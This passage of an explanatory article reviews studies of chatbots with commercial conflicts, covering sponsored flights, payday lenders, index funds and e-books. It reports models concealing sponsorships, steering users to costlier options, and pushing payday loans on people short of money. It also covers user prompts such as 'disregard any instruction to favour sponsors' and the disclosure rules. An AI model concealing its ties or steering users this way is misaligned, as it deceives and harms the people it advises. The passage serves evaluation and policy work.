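On average, the models concealed the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time and the price 21 per cent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus favoured the sponsor least in the first test but almost never disclosed the sponsorship in the second, so a single honesty score would obscure the difference between the two results.

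These replies could be true and still leave the customer knowing little about which flight is better, so penalising false statements would not help her.

Customers also learn little from a chatbot's silence about sponsorship. Suppose half of a chatbot's recommendations are for sponsors, and it conceals the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time. When it mentions no sponsor, the chance that there is one falls only from 50 to 39 per cent. At Claude 4.5 Opus's average concealment rate of 98 per cent, it would fall to 49 per cent. Unravelling won't protect a customer who has never heard of the cheaper flight, because she has no reason to ask why the chatbot didn't mention it.

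The most serious failures came in a test with payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. The system prompt instructed the model to promote two such lenders "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". The users were short of money for needs such as rent, a car repair or a brother's insulin. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1 per cent of replies. The nine other models for which Wu and colleagues give results did so in at least 60 per cent. The instruction does not excuse these recommendations, because it was conditional on the user's benefit.

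### Asking for a comparison

Maier and colleagues repeated the flight test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. To see whether users could protect themselves, they then added one of four short requests to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

| Customer's added request | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
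|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The request for a table worked best, but it also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. On the open-weight models, that instruction worked nearly as well without the table, so the table may have contributed little. The remedy is therefore most convincing when the customer can state what she wants in a few words. Someone who needs advice because she doesn't know how to compare two pensions can't give the model such an instruction.

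A table may still help by showing the customer the alternatives, so she can check the prices herself instead of relying on the chatbot's recommendation. For this to work, the chatbot must include every option, and in this test the model had only two flights to list.

Instructions from the operator were less reliable than requests from the customer. When Wu and colleagues added a line telling the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, sometimes over 90 per cent of the time. In Maier and colleagues' test, the same line lowered the rate at which GPT-4o recommended the sponsor from 45 to 26 per cent, while the customer's request for a table lowered it to zero. The comparison favours the customer's request, though, because that request named a decision rule and the operator's line didn't.

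Maier and colleagues point out that a customer has to know about the trick to use it. They also doubt that it would help people in financial distress, who can't shop around. In their version of the payday test, the ten open-weight models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. They didn't try the added requests in this test, so it is still unknown whether asking for a table of loan costs would help.

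The payday loan figures come from a keyword search that also counts replies warning against such loans. Maier and colleagues put this overcount below 2 per cent after reading 30 replies, but 30 replies are too few to support that estimate. Even if none of them contained a warning, the true share of warnings could be close to 10 per cent. The failure would still be very common after correcting for an overcount of that size.

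The way replies were judged made a larger difference in the flight test. The sponsored rate for the same 1,000 replies was 47, 65 or 71 per cent depending on which model judged them, although the rates after the customer's requests differed by less than 5 points between judges. An early version of the analysis gave 4.7 per cent because the judge ran out of space before answering.

The two studies' baselines for GPT-3.5 Turbo are on different scales, although Maier and colleagues also say that theirs, α = 0.81, nearly matches Wu and colleagues' 0.86. The 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69 per cent, while Wu and colleagues' fit statistics make sense only if 0.86 is already a probability. The replication confirms that sponsorship sways many models, but it doesn't establish by how much.

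### Investors and a conflicted chatbot

Those tests had no real customers. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) studied how people respond to a chatbot with a conflict of interest. Their online experiment, run from the University of Bayreuth, had 3,700 participants. Each investor first decided how much of a regular income to put into an index fund, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units on each payment and 9 per cent of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3 per cent.

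Which provider was better depended on how much the investor paid in each period, not on how the index moved. An investor who pays in x each period ends up with an amount proportional to (x − 2) × 0.91 with A and (x − 6) × 0.97 with B. A is better if x is 45 (39.1 against 37.8), and B is better if x is 100 (91.2 against 89.2). The two are equal when x is about 67.

The adviser was GPT-5 mini, which had access to the fees and the investor's payment. When the researchers asked it for the better provider, it was right 99 per cent of the time. In the experiment, they told it to promote one of the two providers, chosen at random. Some investors used a chatbot that was presented neutrally. Others learned that their bank provided the chatbot and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on the investor's choice, but not which choice triggered the bonus. A third group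 talked to a person who earned £2.50 if the investor chose a particular provider.

The table shows how many investors chose the better provider. Without advice, 63.7 per cent did.

| Adviser | Promoting the better provider | Promoting the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, bank's interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Untrained person, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
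| Financial adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Disclosing the bank's interest made no significant difference. The chatbot also influenced investors more than untrained people did. Its lead over the professional advisers was smaller, and it was less certain because only 200 investors met a professional.

If the chatbot is equally likely to promote either provider, these figures imply that investors choose correctly 61 per cent of the time with the neutral chatbot and 63 per cent with the bank's. That is no better than no advice, even though the chatbot nearly always gives the right answer when asked for it.

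Good judgement gave investors limited protection against a biased chatbot. Among those who paid in enough to make B the better choice, 88 per cent chose B when they had no advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted A.

The chatbot could have this effect using only true statements. It could promote A by pointing to its lower charge on each payment, or B by pointing to its lower percentage fee. About 91 per cent of the chatbots' conversations mentioned fees. An investor could have protected herself by asking for the final value under each provider, which the chatbot could easily have calculated.

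However, choosing the wrong provider cost someone who invested the full 100 units each period only about 6 pence on average. People might check a chatbot's advice more carefully before choosing a real pension, although real fees are harder to compare.

### Labels and warnings

The bank's disclosure may have failed because it was vague. Investors knew the bank had an interest, but not in which provider, so they couldn't tell which way to correct for it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a more specific warning. They had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a randomly chosen fifth of the titles were sponsored. Some used a search page and others a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek v3.2. Detection in the table is the share of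 the titles a reader named as promoted that were sponsored, counting readers who noticed no bias as zero.

| How readers encountered the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
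| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Even with a label on each sponsored book, the fall from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent wasn't statistically significant, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation for the bank's result. Unlike in Wu and colleagues' flight test, the five models didn't differ significantly in their effect, probably because this chatbot was directly ordered to persuade, which left less room for the model's own judgement. Choosing a sponsored book was also less harmful than overpaying for a flight, because the researchers had picked the sponsored titles at random.

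Disclosure worked better in a study of political persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people were less persuaded on policy issues when a notice disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and methods. A notice that only identified the chatbot as AI did not provide this extra protection. The estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues. People may resist persuasion more when they already hold a view, whereas someone choosing between unfamiliar funds has little to weigh against the advice. Warnings about human advisers have had similarly mixed results.

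### Chatbot advertising and its rules

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. The ads appear on its free and low-cost tiers, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees them. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company had changed its ad rules four times since March and allowed some ads for health and finance. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced tests of "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that represent a business and talk to users who click on its ad. Those users have a reason to suspect bias, unlike the customers in the flight test.

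The newest models that Wu and colleagues tested date from late 2025. Evidence on later models is limited but suggests that the differences between developers remain. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a security study of AI systems that make purchases, found that recent Claude Opus models followed an instruction to promote a product in 3 to 4 per cent of 90 scenarios, and Grok models in 52 to 59 per cent.

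American law already covers some of this conduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats it as deceptive to present a ranking as objective when payments determine the order, and Wu and colleagues think that hiding a sponsorship in a chatbot's answer could break the same rule. The FTC's endorsement guidance also calls for disclosing commercial ties that could affect how people interpret a recommendation. But *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that ordinary ad labels assume a separate advertisement to put the label on, and there isn't one when sponsorship changes which products a chatbot mentions and how it describes them.

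Zac and Gal gave 265 shoppers €15 to spend on clothing and let them keep the change. Those who used a chatbot spent more than those who used ordinary search, especially when the researchers had told the chatbot to steer them towards expensive items. The chatbot users' products had no better ratings. Consumer law mostly targets false claims, omissions and recognisable advertising, but these chatbots influenced shoppers through the brands they showed and how they described them.

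A proposed FTC policy statement warns that companies that "alter or steer" AI outputs risk deceiving consumers. But according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the statement is about changes companies make to comply with state AI laws, not about advertising.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required most chatbots to make clear that they are AI. Greubel and colleagues note that this disclosure doesn't reveal whose interests the chatbot serves. EU financial law goes further by requiring firms that give investment advice to act in the client's best interests and consider whether an equivalent product would suit the client, even if a chatbot gives the advice. A chatbot that recommends a provider but no particular product, as in Greubel and colleagues' experiment, may fall outside these rules. In the United States, brokers who advise retail customers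 can't meet their duties through disclosure alone.

Enforcing such duties requires evidence of how the advice affects users, and companies rarely collect it. According to *TourMart* (2026), travel platforms rely on standard notices, internal prompt rules and tests of whether customers book. A booking counts as a success in those tests whether the chatbot found the customer a better hotel or steered her to one that paid more commission.

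Greubel and colleagues propose checking the recommendations themselves. A firm could not recommend a product if another offered the same benefits and always left the client with at least as much money, unless the firm documented a reason specific to that client. This rule would catch the worse index fund without anyone having to prove what the chatbot intended or what the user understood. It would be harder to apply to hotels or books, because a firm can nearly always name some way the sponsored product is better.
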